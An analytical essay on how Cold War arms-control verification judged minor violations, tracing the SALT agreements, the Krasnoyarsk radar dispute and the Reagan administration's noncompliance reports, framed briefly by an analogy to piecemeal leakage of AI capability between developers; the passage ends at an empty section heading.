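# Adding up minor violations, from the Krasnoyarsk radar to piecemeal leakage of AI knowledge

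## Small violations and the standards for judging them

A minor violation of an arms control agreement is a breach, or an apparent breach, too small on its own to change the military balance that the agreement protects. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements on nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and from the middle of that decade American critics accused the Soviet side of small violations, such as dismantling old missile launchers late, spreading canvas over submarine yards, and encoding the signals from missile tests. Few of these acts could have endangered the United States by themselves. The dispute was about what they added up to, and it peaked in the 1980s over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

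A similar dispute now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where capability can pass between developers in three ways. Companies hire researchers, who bring their knowledge with them. Algorithmic insights leak; these are insights into training or design methods that give more capability for the same computing power. Developers also use distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A single hire, leaked method or batch of copied outputs may look minor, but people disagree about what many of them add up to.

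### What the agreements limited

The two governments signed a pair of agreements in May 1972, at the end of the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was meant to prevent either side from building a nationwide shield against missiles, or a base for one, on the reasoning that neither would dare attack while the other could still strike back, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors each, which a 1974 protocol cut to one site, and required any new early-warning radar to stand on the country's border and face outwards. The other agreement, a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, froze the number of fixed land-based launchers, at about 1,618 Soviet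 and 1,054 American by the count in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The SALT II Treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, went further in limiting the characteristics of weapons and restricted the coding of telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight.

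None of these agreements provided for inspectors in either country. Each side monitored the other with satellites, radars and listening posts, which the treaties call national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the United States Congress, points out that the 1972 texts did not specify which activities would count as impeding this monitoring. Many of the later complaints arose from that omission.

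### A private channel for complaints

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where the two governments could raise questions about compliance, including situations they considered ambiguous. They set it up by a memorandum of 21 December 1972, and both brought questions to it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' treaty history. Each side sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation. The commission had no power to impose sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, so it relied on the two delegations persuading each other.

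They did this in private. Allan Krass defended the practice in "Technology and politics", a chapter of *Verification*, his 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He argued that if a negligent or disobedient subordinate is responsible for an apparent breach, a public accusation makes the government defend the culprit, whereas a private complaint might have got the problem fixed.

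The channel worked about as well as it ever did in one case in 1976. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union put new missile launchers to sea only if it dismantled old ones on a fixed schedule, and it had fallen behind. Before the Americans could complain, the Soviet delegation acknowledged in the SCC that the dismantling of 41 old launchers was late, promised to finish by 1 June, and accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until the work was done. The State Department later reported that the Soviets had kept both promises, though it noted some "minor procedural discrepancies" at the sites.

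Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, describes most American complaints about the treaty as falling into its gray areas, which the two sides then narrowed by working out agreed statements, for instance on what it means to test a component "in ABM mode". This arrangement weakened after the change of government in Washington in 1981. Everard, in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, finds that the administration heavily downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, while allegations of Soviet cheating in the press made useful dialogue harder. Handling complaints in private had also left a weakness for critics to exploit. Krass, who wanted the commission restored, conceded that the secrecy around verification had gone much too far and that the public had little but leaks and guesswork to judge by.

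### Technical, ambiguous and militarily significant

The late dismantling is a fair example of a technical violation, meaning conduct that breaks the letter of a rule but, its defenders say, leaves its purpose intact. The schedule was meant to prevent old launchers from firing missiles alongside the new ones, and the State Department was satisfied that the old launchers could not fire or quickly return to service.

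Conduct is ambiguous when the evidence or the wording of the rule is too unclear to classify it firmly as a breach. In 1973 American satellites found the Soviets digging some 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design in their missile fields. New missile silos would have violated the freeze, but the Soviets said that these were hardened launch control posts, which the agreement allowed. In early 1977, after years of discussion and a review of the intelligence, the United States accepted this and closed the matter. The doubt in that case was about the facts, whereas the doubt about the SS-19 missile was about the rule. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the Soviet negotiators had refused to define "heavy". The Americans declared on their own that they would count as heavy any missile larger than the biggest existing light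 missile, which had a volume of about 69 cubic metres. The SS-19 had a volume of roughly 100 cubic metres, so it exceeded the American limit, but on the State Department's own reading it did not violate any provision of the agreement.

A militarily significant violation is one large enough to alter the military balance. As of 1985, Krass knew of none that had been discovered between the United States and the Soviet Union, and he thought the reasons were practical. With thousands of warheads on each side, cheating would have to be enormous to matter, and projects on that scale take years and involve a great many people. He examined an American scenario in which the Soviets hide 500 multiple-warhead missiles in ordinary-looking sheds across the country. He found no step of it believable, from assembling the missiles unseen to trusting that the victim would not retaliate.

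Whether a breach is clear and whether it is large are separate matters. The Krasnoyarsk radar ended up in American records as a clear-cut violation that was not militarily significant, according to *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005). Hafemeister is a physicist who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

### Adequate verification, then effective verification

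No monitoring system catches everything, so American governments needed some rule for how much detection was enough. President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his charge to the SALT delegation. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations used it in much the same sense, to mean that the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately.

Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, gave the fullest defence of this standard when he testified for SALT II. He argued that it put a cheater in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to go unnoticed would bring no military gain worth the political risk of exposure, and cheating large enough to affect the balance would be visible in time to counter it. This argument is strong for any single act of cheating but weaker for a long series of small ones, because it relies on political risk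 to deter what the military standard ignores. A government that gets away with one small breach may reasonably lower its estimate of the risk of the next. Krass, who sided with Brown, acknowledged that verification does not significantly deter "the minor stretching of limits".

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Woolf explains that its officials believed the Soviet Union had shown it would break provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States would suffer politically if others saw it tolerating this. They therefore wanted to detect lesser violations as well. But the definition that lasted did not mention them. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, gave it during hearings on the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. He said that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily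 significant way", the United States should be able to detect this in time to respond effectively and so deny it the benefit. This definition added the phrase about denying the benefit but kept the threshold from the 1970s. Woolf judges that the two standards looked quite similar when officials testified for a treaty.

James Baker, secretary of state under the first President Bush, tried to close the gap in 1992. At the hearings on the START I treaty, he repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, calls the result the "Nitze-Baker standard" and considers it the closest thing to an official test yet offered. Baker's addition improves the definition in principle, but it covers only what monitors should be able to detect. It doesn't specify how many marginal violations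 make a pattern, how serious a pattern has to be, or what a government should do on finding one. The statistical and legal rules that could fill the gap come from other fields.

A proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives clearly shows how far military and political judgements can differ. Its proponents would have called the ban adequately verifiable if monitors could detect, with reasonable probability, secret production or diversion of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That is one per cent a year, or about 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. This was tiny compared with the existing arsenals, but Krass estimated that it was enough for at least 1,000 weapons a year. Brown remarked that a president accused of accepting such a margin would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

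### Krass on what the argument was about

Krass did not think better definitions would settle any of this. He borrowed a division of American opinion into three schools. The "substantive" school cared only about violations that mattered militarily. Gerard Smith, who had led the SALT I negotiations, dismissed the Reagan administration's charges, arguing that the alleged violations had not altered the balance of power. The "legalistic" school held that every violation counted, because compliance with small provisions is a test of a partner's good faith and a country that overlooks small violations loses credibility when it objects to large ones. The "metaphysical" school started from suspicion, and its motto was that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. Krass observed that this is a tautology, so no evidence could count against it.

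Krass traced the split between the schools to a disagreement about nuclear doctrine. Some people believed that nuclear weapons serve mainly to deter their use by others. If so, a country that can retaliate after any attack need not fear modest changes in the numbers of weapons, and small breaches matter little. Others believed that even a marginal lead brings political leverage, which makes small breaches worth committing and worth stopping. People chose a verification standard to match their doctrine, so arguments over verification were "very often surrogates" for arguments over doctrine and over whether to have arms control at all. His best evidence is that three administrations gave SALT excellent reports on compliance, while a fourth emphatically rejected it on what he considered the same evidence.

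This explains a lot, though probably less than he wanted. He describes a tendency without counting who held which views, and he writes as a committed supporter of arms control. More importantly, people can have the legalistic worry without holding the doctrine he attaches to it. Someone who thinks nuclear superiority is useless can still want to know whether the other government keeps its promises, since the next treaty depends on the answer.

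### Summing gains and inferring intent

In a 1978 Heritage Foundation paper, the congressional fellow John Behuncik argued for taking small breaches seriously before the Reagan administration took up the case. The State Department had conceded in a report that some cheating might go undetected, but maintained that anything large enough to change the nuclear balance would come to light in time. Behuncik replied that this was little comfort if the danger lay in "incremental infractions" and their cumulative effect on the balance. He also complained that the Soviets had reported dismantling some surplus launchers at a test site when several were still in place. The launchers were already out of action and had no strategic significance, as the State Department had said, but Behuncik found even minor deviations interesting "for what they reveal about Soviet behavior".

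Adding up minor violations can mean asking whether many small gains sum to a large one, or asking whether many small breaches reveal bad faith, meaning an intention to break the agreement or to conceal breaches of it. The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. A careless bureaucracy could overshoot a limit year after year until the balance shifted, with nobody at the top intending it. A government could also lie repeatedly about derelict launchers and gain nothing.

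To add up the gains from small violations, an analyst needs a common unit, a total, and a level at which the total starts to matter. For the proposed ban on nuclear explosives, the unit was tonnes of material, the total was counted over ten years, and the threshold was a tenth of the stockpile. Behuncik's paper, which has no unit, total or threshold, lists a dozen allegations, among them late dismantling, a net over a test silo, an air-defence radar that may have tracked ballistic missiles, and a suspected laser attack on satellites. It does not try to add them up, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The biggest military gain on the list, the larger payload of the SS-19, came from a missile that the agreement did not forbid, so it could not be included in a sum of violations.

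Whether conduct shows bad intent depends on how well bad faith explains it compared with the other explanations, and hardly at all on the size of the gain. Critics saw the Soviet coding of missile test data as concealment, but Krass thought that a government trying to hide an illegal missile could hardly pick a clumsier way than an even more obvious violation. He suggested that the Soviets might be responding to what they saw as American violations, or pressing the United States to ratify SALT II, or that one part of their bureaucracy might be at odds with another. He could not show which explanation was right. A longer list of incidents helps to decide only if the innocent explanations become less likely as the list grows. They do not if every incident has the same innocent explanation, or if the same suspicious analysts interpreted them all.

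The two questions meet at one point, in Behuncik's conclusions. He reasoned that if the violations the United States had detected showed what the Soviets were like, there might be others of similar or greater size in places it could not watch. He was using a judgement about intent to estimate the violations missing from the sum. This is legitimate as far as the judgement is sound, since a known cheat is more likely than an honest party to be cheating elsewhere. But the unseen violations cannot then serve as further proof of bad faith, because the only reason for believing in them was the bad faith already assumed.

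## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the arguments over it, 1983 to 1988

Many of the complaints of the 1970s concerned things that were hard to see, or that mattered only on a strict reading of the rules. In July 1983 American reconnaissance satellites found a much plainer case, a very large radar that the Soviet Union was building at Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), a *Washington Times* article that drew on a leaked secret report, described a complex 479 feet long and 288 feet wide, with a flat bank of fixed antennas 22 storeys tall. The nearest border, with Mongolia, was more than 450 miles away, and the radar instead faced north-east, across some 3,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, towards Alaska and the North Pacific.

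The Krasnoyarsk radar was a phased array. Older radars sweep the sky by turning a dish, but a phased array has many small, fixed antennas. Its operators steer the beam electronically, in thousandths of a second, by shifting the timing of the signal from one antenna to the next. This lets the radar follow many objects at once, which is useful both for warning of a missile attack and for shooting down the missiles. That is why the argument over its purpose lasted for years.

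### Why position and direction mattered

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, required each side "not to deploy in the future" any radar for early warning of strategic missile attack except "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". If the Krasnoyarsk radar was an early-warning radar, it met neither condition.

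A defence against missiles needs warning radars, which detect an attack from far away, and battle-management radars, which follow each warhead closely enough to send an interceptor after it. A large phased array may be able to do some of both jobs, so the negotiators could not separate them just by banning a type of machine, and they relied heavily on geography. A coastal radar that looks out to sea detects incoming warheads but loses them once they have passed overhead, so it is little help in defending a city or a missile field behind it. The Federation of American Scientists gives this as the reason for the rule in its treaty history. A radar deep inland that looks out across the country can keep watching warheads as they come down over that territory, which is where interceptors would have to meet them. Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert, adds in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk*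 (2019) that a radar's frequency and design also helped to tell the two kinds apart. He says the rule was meant to spare each side from having to assume the worst about the other's radars.

The rule also gave early warning. Large radars are the slowest part of a missile defence to build, so a country that put them up inland would reveal its plans years before it had a defence. *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, called the rate of building them very likely the most severe restriction on a sudden break-out from the treaty. The American arms control agency estimated the times involved in a draft that Staples (1987), in *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions*, sent to other departments for comment. It would take at least three to five years to build a new missile-defence radar and bring it into operation, and two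 to five years to complete a launch complex.

However, an agreed statement attached to the treaty allowed phased-array radars for five purposes, and one of them, tracking objects in space, had no restriction on location. Whether an inland radar was lawful could therefore depend on its purpose.

### The space-tracking explanation

The United States raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in the autumn of 1983. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, asked the Soviets to stop work until the two sides had settled the question. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge groundless. According to Gertz, Starodubov said the radar was for tracking objects in outer space. It would, he said, follow manned spacecraft launched from the Tyuratam and Plesetsk ranges, monitor their landings, and help verify that both sides were keeping their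 obligations in space.

Ellis replied that American analysts had compared the radar's position and direction with the Soviet space programme and found that they did not fit. The radar could not monitor current manned spacecraft as they launched, entered orbit or landed. It would not improve existing coverage of space flights even if the craft flew in orbits tilted up to 70 degrees from the equator. The Americans also saw no use for it in checking American compliance with any agreement.

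The building itself was further evidence, because it closely resembled other large phased arrays that the Soviets had themselves identified as missile-warning radars. Western analysts called these the Pechora class, and eight were operating or under construction. Together they covered almost every approach to the country. The main exception was the north-east, where the Krasnoyarsk radar pointed, and the leaked report described this as the last remaining gap in Soviet coverage. The Defense Department also wrote in 1987 that the radar could be the final link in a Soviet warning system, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site*.

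Starodubov's explanation was not wholly false, as Arms Control Wonk concedes, since a radar that can track warheads can also track satellites. Each of the American points, taken alone, also has an innocent explanation. A ministry might well reuse a proven design for a new purpose to save money. But it would be a strange coincidence if a space-tracking radar had the shape of a warning radar, filled the gap in the warning network, and was badly placed for the space flights it was supposed to watch. These facts are independent of each other and all bear on the purpose of a single radar, so here the evidence does add up.

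Some arguments against the Soviet account were poor. Robert Jastrow, an American space scientist whom Gertz quoted, argued that the radar could not track launches because the Soviet space centre lay hundreds of miles to its east, but both launch ranges lie to the west.

### A warning radar or something worse

Some American critics thought the radar was meant for managing a nuclear battle, and was not merely a warning station in the wrong place. Soon after the discovery, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* presented it as a sign of preparations to fight a nuclear war. The paper argued that the radar would help the Soviets predict where warheads would land and manage a battle against them, and so breached Article I, the ban on a national defence or a base for one. Twenty senators, among them Bob Dole and John McCain, made this case most fully in a 1988 letter to President Reagan,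 which is attached to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. They wrote that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar in Safeguard, the national defence that the United States had planned in 1969, that it stood near important missile fields, and that the Soviets had given up at least six minutes of warning by setting it so far inland. They concluded that its purpose was battle management.

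The claim that the radar's location lost six minutes of warning is plausible, because a warhead covers roughly 2,500 kilometres in that time and the radar was set back about that far from the north-eastern coast. It is odd for a government to build a warning radar that gives less warning. The leaked report apparently ruled out early warning as the radar's purpose for this reason, which is hard to reconcile with its own finding that the radar closed the gap in early-warning coverage. The lost minutes do show that the builders accepted a worse warning radar in exchange for something else. The senators supposed that this was battle management, but a cheaper site would explain the choice equally well, and Soviet officials later said the motive was to save money.

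The radar's technical design counts against the senators' argument. It reportedly worked at about 150 megahertz, a wavelength of two metres and less than a tenth of the frequency of modern battle-management radars. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. The receiver was about 80 metres across, so the beam would have been about 0.025 radians wide, or 25 kilometres at a range of 1,000 kilometres. Operators can locate a target more precisely than that, but an antenna of the same size at ten times the frequency would have a beam a tenth as wide. Nuclear explosions also disturb the upper atmosphere, which degrades low-frequency signals more, and a battle-management radar would have to work in those conditions. The high power that impressed the senators increases a radar's range but does not fix either problem.

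The CIA was also unconvinced. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, told Congress that the radar was "potentially quite vulnerable" and that some analysts therefore doubted its value to a future missile defence (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). In a 1987 draft, the arms control agency wrote that all such radars had some inherent capability for battle management, depending on their location and orientation. But it declined to say that the government had classed them as battle-management radars, and it acknowledged that views differed on whether they would suit a widespread defence. It put the chance that the Soviets would deploy such a defence in the late 1980s or early 1990s at roughly 10 per cent. The administration's public reports nonetheless combined the radar with other Soviet conduct in an aggregate finding that the country might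 be preparing a national missile defence.

Others accepted that the radar was a problem but denied that it mattered much. In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the American charges, even if all were true, would amount strategically to "Not much." The United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines that the Soviets could not find. Only a missile defence might shake confidence in them, and the radar at issue was a single enormous, vulnerable installation whose purpose was open to dispute. This is the "substantive" view that Krass described, and it is hard to fault as a judgement of the military balance, but it does not answer the point about time. The rule was meant to make preparations visible years before they became dangerous, so a violation was always likely to look harmless when it was found.

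### Four hours inside the building

In September 1987 the Soviet government took the unprecedented step of letting Americans visit the radar. Three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, went with four congressional staff members and two outside scientists. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they spent four hours at the site and saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter. They brought back about 1,000 photographs, more than two hours of videotape and some concrete samples.

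The visitors found the station shoddily built and judged it at least two years from completion. They saw no sign of reinforcement against a nuclear blast. Most floors had windows, and the radar was to draw its power from outside. They doubted the station could ever serve in a missile defence. Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, concluded that its most likely purpose was early warning, and that it would be only marginally efficient at that.

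*The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article on the visit, described a hollow shell with no antennas or other equipment to send or receive signals. Corrugated metal covered the receiving face and would have blocked any radar signal, although a French satellite picture from late 1986 had seemed to show both buildings covered in a material that lets radar waves through. Inside, someone appeared to have crudely cut the cables to some gauges. The article left open whether the Soviets were building, salvaging or mothballing the station.

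The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* warned against reading too much into the radar's bad concrete. Soviet tanks and aircraft were also crude, but they worked, and all radars have to stand above ground, hardened or not. It added that if the Soviets planned to strike first, even a mediocre battle-management radar might cope with the few missiles the United States had left to fire back, whether or not the radar survived for long afterwards. That scenario is coherent, but it would fit almost any radar, so it gives no particular reason to think that this one was for battle management. The visit is better evidence of the radar's design than of the intentions behind it. The hosts chose what to show, and a State Department spokesman, Charles Redman, pointed out that they wanted good publicity just before a meeting of foreign ministers.

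The delegation also announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". This was the one serious attempt by Americans to find the radar legal, and it relied on the argument that a station that does not work yet is not "deployed". The *Signal* article answered that the treaty counts installations under construction, and that the American definition of "deploy" was to site or locate something at a particular place. The first point is weaker than it looks, because that clause of the treaty covers the components of missile defences, and its list of components does not include early-warning radars. The definition is a stronger argument, and the purpose of the rule is stronger still. If the limits on siting worked by giving years of notice, allowing an inland radar until it was switched on would give no notice.

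Hardly any prominent supporter of arms control took the delegation's line. In 1984, Gerard Smith, the former SALT negotiator, and the former officials McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan and Robert McNamara called the radar "a violation of the express language of the treaty". The Reagan administration was then still calling it "almost certainly" a violation, and only later called it a definite one. Spurgeon Keeny, who ran the Arms Control Association, recalled this in *Radar Violation*, a letter to a newspaper, after a columnist had accused Smith and others of denying the breach. The four men also thought that a single vulnerable radar would matter little to any large-scale break-out. Paul Warnke, who had negotiated SALT II for President Carter, took a similar position in December 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Warnke*, 1987). He called Krasnoyarsk the only Soviet violation, said that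 Washington should demand its elimination as part of a compromise on missile defence, and said that the administration's other charges "just don't hold water".

The Senate had already voted 93 to 2 for a February 1987 resolution, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, that called the radar a clear violation. People who disagreed about nearly everything else in arms control agreed on this and disputed only what the radar implied. Warnke could condemn it and still think well of the Soviet record because he considered it a single breach, while the administration considered it part of a pattern.

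### Thule and Fylingdales

Soon after Ellis first complained, the Soviet side began to complain about American radars. The United States had long operated warning radars at Thule in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and on Fylingdales Moor in Yorkshire. In July 1983, the month in which satellites found the Siberian site, the US Air Force gave Raytheon a contract to build a large phased array at Thule, and it was working by mid-1987. Construction of a second began at Fylingdales in 1989. The Soviet government made its charges public in 1985, and in early 1987 the Thule radar became a major issue in Danish politics (Fischer 1993, *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland*).

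*Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, an internal Soviet paper of November 1987 in the National Security Archive, sets out the Soviet accusation against two American radars. Six senior officials, including the foreign minister and the head of the KGB, wrote that Article VI forbade phased-array warning radars outside the national territory, and that the two radars had characteristics similar to those of missile-defence radars. The United States answered that warning radars had stood at both places when the two governments signed the treaty, and that it was only modernising them.

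The treaty text favours the Soviet side, although less decisively than the officials claimed. Article VI(b) does not mention phased arrays, but it limits warning radars deployed "in the future" to the periphery of a country's own territory, which for the United States excludes Greenland and Yorkshire. Article VII, on modernisation, covers "ABM systems or their components". If warning radars are not components, Article VII cannot protect the new radars, and Article VI(b) applies to them. If they are components, Article VII may permit the upgrade, but another article prohibits deploying components abroad. An analyst named Schwartz made this last point in *Updating radars violates treaty* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1986).

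The remaining American defence rests on the word "deploy". If it means to site something at a particular place, then arguably the United States had deployed its radars long before 1972, and replacing one on the same spot is not a new deployment. That reading is somewhat plausible for Thule, where the new array sat on an existing radar platform, and less so for Fylingdales, where it needed a new building beside the old radars. Anyone defending it must also explain why a replacement may use different technology, since the agreed statement put strict limits on phased arrays that had never applied to the dishes they replaced. In 1980 the Air Force told Congress of a decision against phased arrays at the two sites, partly because they might conflict with the treaty.

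The Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed about the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales. Smith and two colleagues thought the radars were probably violations, while Sidney Graybeal, later the first American commissioner on the SCC, strongly defended them. John Rhinelander, the delegation's legal adviser, rated Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70 on a scale from zero, for full compliance, to 100, for the clearest possible violation. His ratings seem more accurate than the claim in the *Radar Race* article that both were as clear a violation as Krasnoyarsk. The United States never disguised what its radars were for, and both sites already had warning radars, whereas Krasnoyarsk was a new site whose purpose the Soviet Union had misrepresented.

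The American radars help test the inferences that people in Washington drew from the Soviet one. Both were too far from the United States to do much for its defence, as even their critics accepted. But Reagan had announced in March 1983 that he wanted a nationwide shield against missiles, so a suspicious analyst in Moscow could have put Thule and that speech together and concluded that the Americans were preparing to break out of the treaty. Few Americans would have thought this fair. Their government had probably breached the same article, but that was compatible with wanting to keep its warning radars up to date.

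In October 1985 Moscow offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at Thule and dropped its plan for Fylingdales. In the summer of 1987 the Danish press reported a proposal to limit the Krasnoyarsk radar's electricity supply and let inspectors confirm that it could track only satellites. The November paper suggested a moratorium on work there in exchange for similar restraint at Fylingdales and talks about the American radars. As a last resort, it proposed dismantling the equipment if both countries gave up their right to leave the treaty for ten years. Washington rejected every offer to trade, saying it could not exchange two lawful radars for an unlawful one. Accepting any of the offers would have meant admitting that the American radars were open to question.

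By the autumn of 1988 the dispute was as much about pride as about radars. In September Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn Krasnoyarsk into an international centre for space research, and in October his government announced that it was handing the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It still asked for matching steps in Greenland and Britain. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, a West European ambassador in Moscow said that the Americans were determined to make the Russians admit a major violation and the Russians were just as determined not to. The United States called the transfer unsatisfactory and kept demanding that the Soviets tear the radar down.

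## How the Reagan reports built a pattern from ambiguous findings, 1984 to 1988

In January 1984, President Reagan began sending Congress a series of reports on Soviet conduct. The Krasnoyarsk radar was one of their subjects, which ranged from germ weapons to the announcement of military exercises, and few of the other findings were as firm. But the administration combined them into what it called a pattern of non-compliance, and Reagan later gave this pattern as his main reason for abandoning the SALT limits in 1986.

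### Seven issues in January 1984

In 1982 Reagan set up a senior group to examine Soviet compliance, and Congress then passed a law asking him for a report. Officials from several agencies argued over the report under Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. One participant called the process "a knockdown, drag-out, blood-on-the-floor free-for-all", according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*.

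In January Reagan (1984) announced "violations and probable violations" on seven issues. Officials expressed no doubt about three. They found that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive biological weapons programme and had a part in toxin and chemical attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, that it had given inadequate notice of a large military exercise in 1981, and that it was encoding missile test data in a way that impeded verification. They rated the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" a violation. On the other three issues they conceded that the evidence was ambiguous, but still called a violation "probable" or "likely".

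One of the three was the SS-25 missile. SALT II allowed each side to test one new type of light land-based missile, and the Soviets had already declared the SS-24 to be theirs. They described the SS-25 as a modernised version of an older missile, which the officials doubted. But the treaty also prohibited testing an existing type of single-warhead missile if the warhead weighed less than half of the payload the missile could carry, because the spare capacity would make it easy to add warheads later. The SS-25 broke that rule in the one test for which the Americans had data, so it was illegal whether it was new or old. The data were thin, but the argument did not depend on anything the Soviets had done elsewhere.

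Another missile, the SS-16, seemed to be in service at a northern test range despite a ban. The third issue was the size of underground nuclear tests, which a 1974 treaty limited to 150 kilotons. Nobody can predict a test's yield exactly, so the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Governments rarely agree in advance on how many minor breaches to overlook. The officials judged that "a number of tests" had probably exceeded the limit, but they were estimating yields from a distance. The tolerance is hard to apply when nobody is sure which tests went over or by how much.

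The officials also argued that known violations harm security "indirectly by inducing suspicion about the existence of undetected violations". John Behuncik had made a similar argument in his 1978 paper. The Krasnoyarsk radar gave this argument some support. As Dewey (1987) pointed out in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, the radar went undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look for it there.

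### The advisory committee's longer list

A panel of outside experts had already gone much further. The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, under William Graham, spent a year on *A Quarter Century of Soviet Compliance Practices Under Arms Control Commitments: 1958–1983* and sent it to Reagan in December 1983. He kept it for ten months, saying he had not had time to study it, until Congress forced its release. A folder of White House papers in the Reagan Library, *Arms Control and Disarmament, General Advisory Committee on*, includes the debate over the release. Representative Norman Dicks asked whether the purpose was to "undercut existing arms control agreements" and reminded the House that the Standing Consultative Commission was supposed to work out such issues in secret. James Courter, who had proposed the release, replied that he only wanted to inform Congress.

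When Reagan (1984) sent the summary to Congress in October, he noted that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved its methods or conclusions. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, the committee had found "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements the Soviet Union was party to. In treaty law, a material breach is one serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end the treaty. A press account reprinted in the Hungarian-American periodical Amerikai Magyar Értesítő (1984) counted 17 such breaches, seven of them involving SALT.

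These totals depended on what the committee chose to count. In the declassified pages of its study, held by the Reagan Library as *GAC (General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament) Report*, the committee concluded that Soviet use of chemical weapons in Afghanistan did not breach any explicit commitment under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, because Moscow had reserved the right not to be bound towards countries outside the protocol, such as Afghanistan. The committee listed the conduct anyway, as a circumvention that might defeat the protocol's purpose. The complaint may well have been fair, since hardly anyone would want to defend gas attacks by pointing to a legal reservation. But a list that mixes circumventions with breaches does not measure how often a government breaks its word.

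The committee also found it "particularly disturbing" that Soviet non-compliance had become markedly more frequent since 1972. The ABM Treaty, the Interim Agreement and the convention banning biological weapons all date from that year. The limit on nuclear tests followed in 1974, the Helsinki accords on European security in 1975 and SALT II in 1979. A government bound by many more rules is likely to break more of them even if its attitude hasn't changed, so a rising count is weak evidence of growing bad faith.

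The Arms Control Association called the findings "largely stale claims". Time agreed about at least one, a charge that Soviet aircraft carriers had passed through the Turkish straits in violation of a 1936 convention that the United States never signed.

### Why the administration added breaches up

In February 1985 Reagan, in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, called the radar and the SS-25 plain violations. He added new issues under the ABM Treaty and expressed concern that the Soviets were preparing a forbidden defence of their whole territory, a suspicion absent from the previous year's findings. He also reported that they were complying with two SALT I rules, on reusing dismantled missile sites and converting old submarines.

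The next report followed in December. Reagan explained why minor violations deserved attention in the secret directive behind it, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985). He wrote that all deliberate violations were equally important as evidence of intent, because they cast doubt on the Soviet commitment to arms control. Violations of little military significance might also become precedents for more threatening ones. Finally, some issues that mattered little individually "could conceivably become significant when taken in the aggregate". Reagan claimed that non-compliance had brought the Soviet Union military gains in several fields, but he gave no example of small gains that had added up to a large one.

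The SS-25 shows how hard it was to count violations. The administration charged the Soviets with testing and deploying a forbidden new type, encoding its test data, hiding which launcher it used, and basing it at old missile sites that SALT I had closed to such use. The last charge replaced February's finding of compliance. Each charge involved a separate rule, so the administration could fairly list them separately. But they all came from one weapons programme, and probably from far fewer than four decisions to break an agreement.

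Some senators multiplied the violations further. In letters to Reagan that autumn, Symms (1985), a Republican senator, and several colleagues counted 32 Soviet violations of SALT that the president had supposedly already confirmed. They derived five more from the deployment of the SS-25, one of them by assuming that this single-warhead missile secretly carried several warheads. NZPA-NYT's *Arms experts fault report*, a news agency account, put the total in the December report at nine violations for all agreements together. Symms also asked Reagan to upgrade two findings under the ABM Treaty, on the testing of air defences and on preparations for a national defence, to unqualified violations. The administration kept both at their lower grades.

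### Five findings and their aggregate

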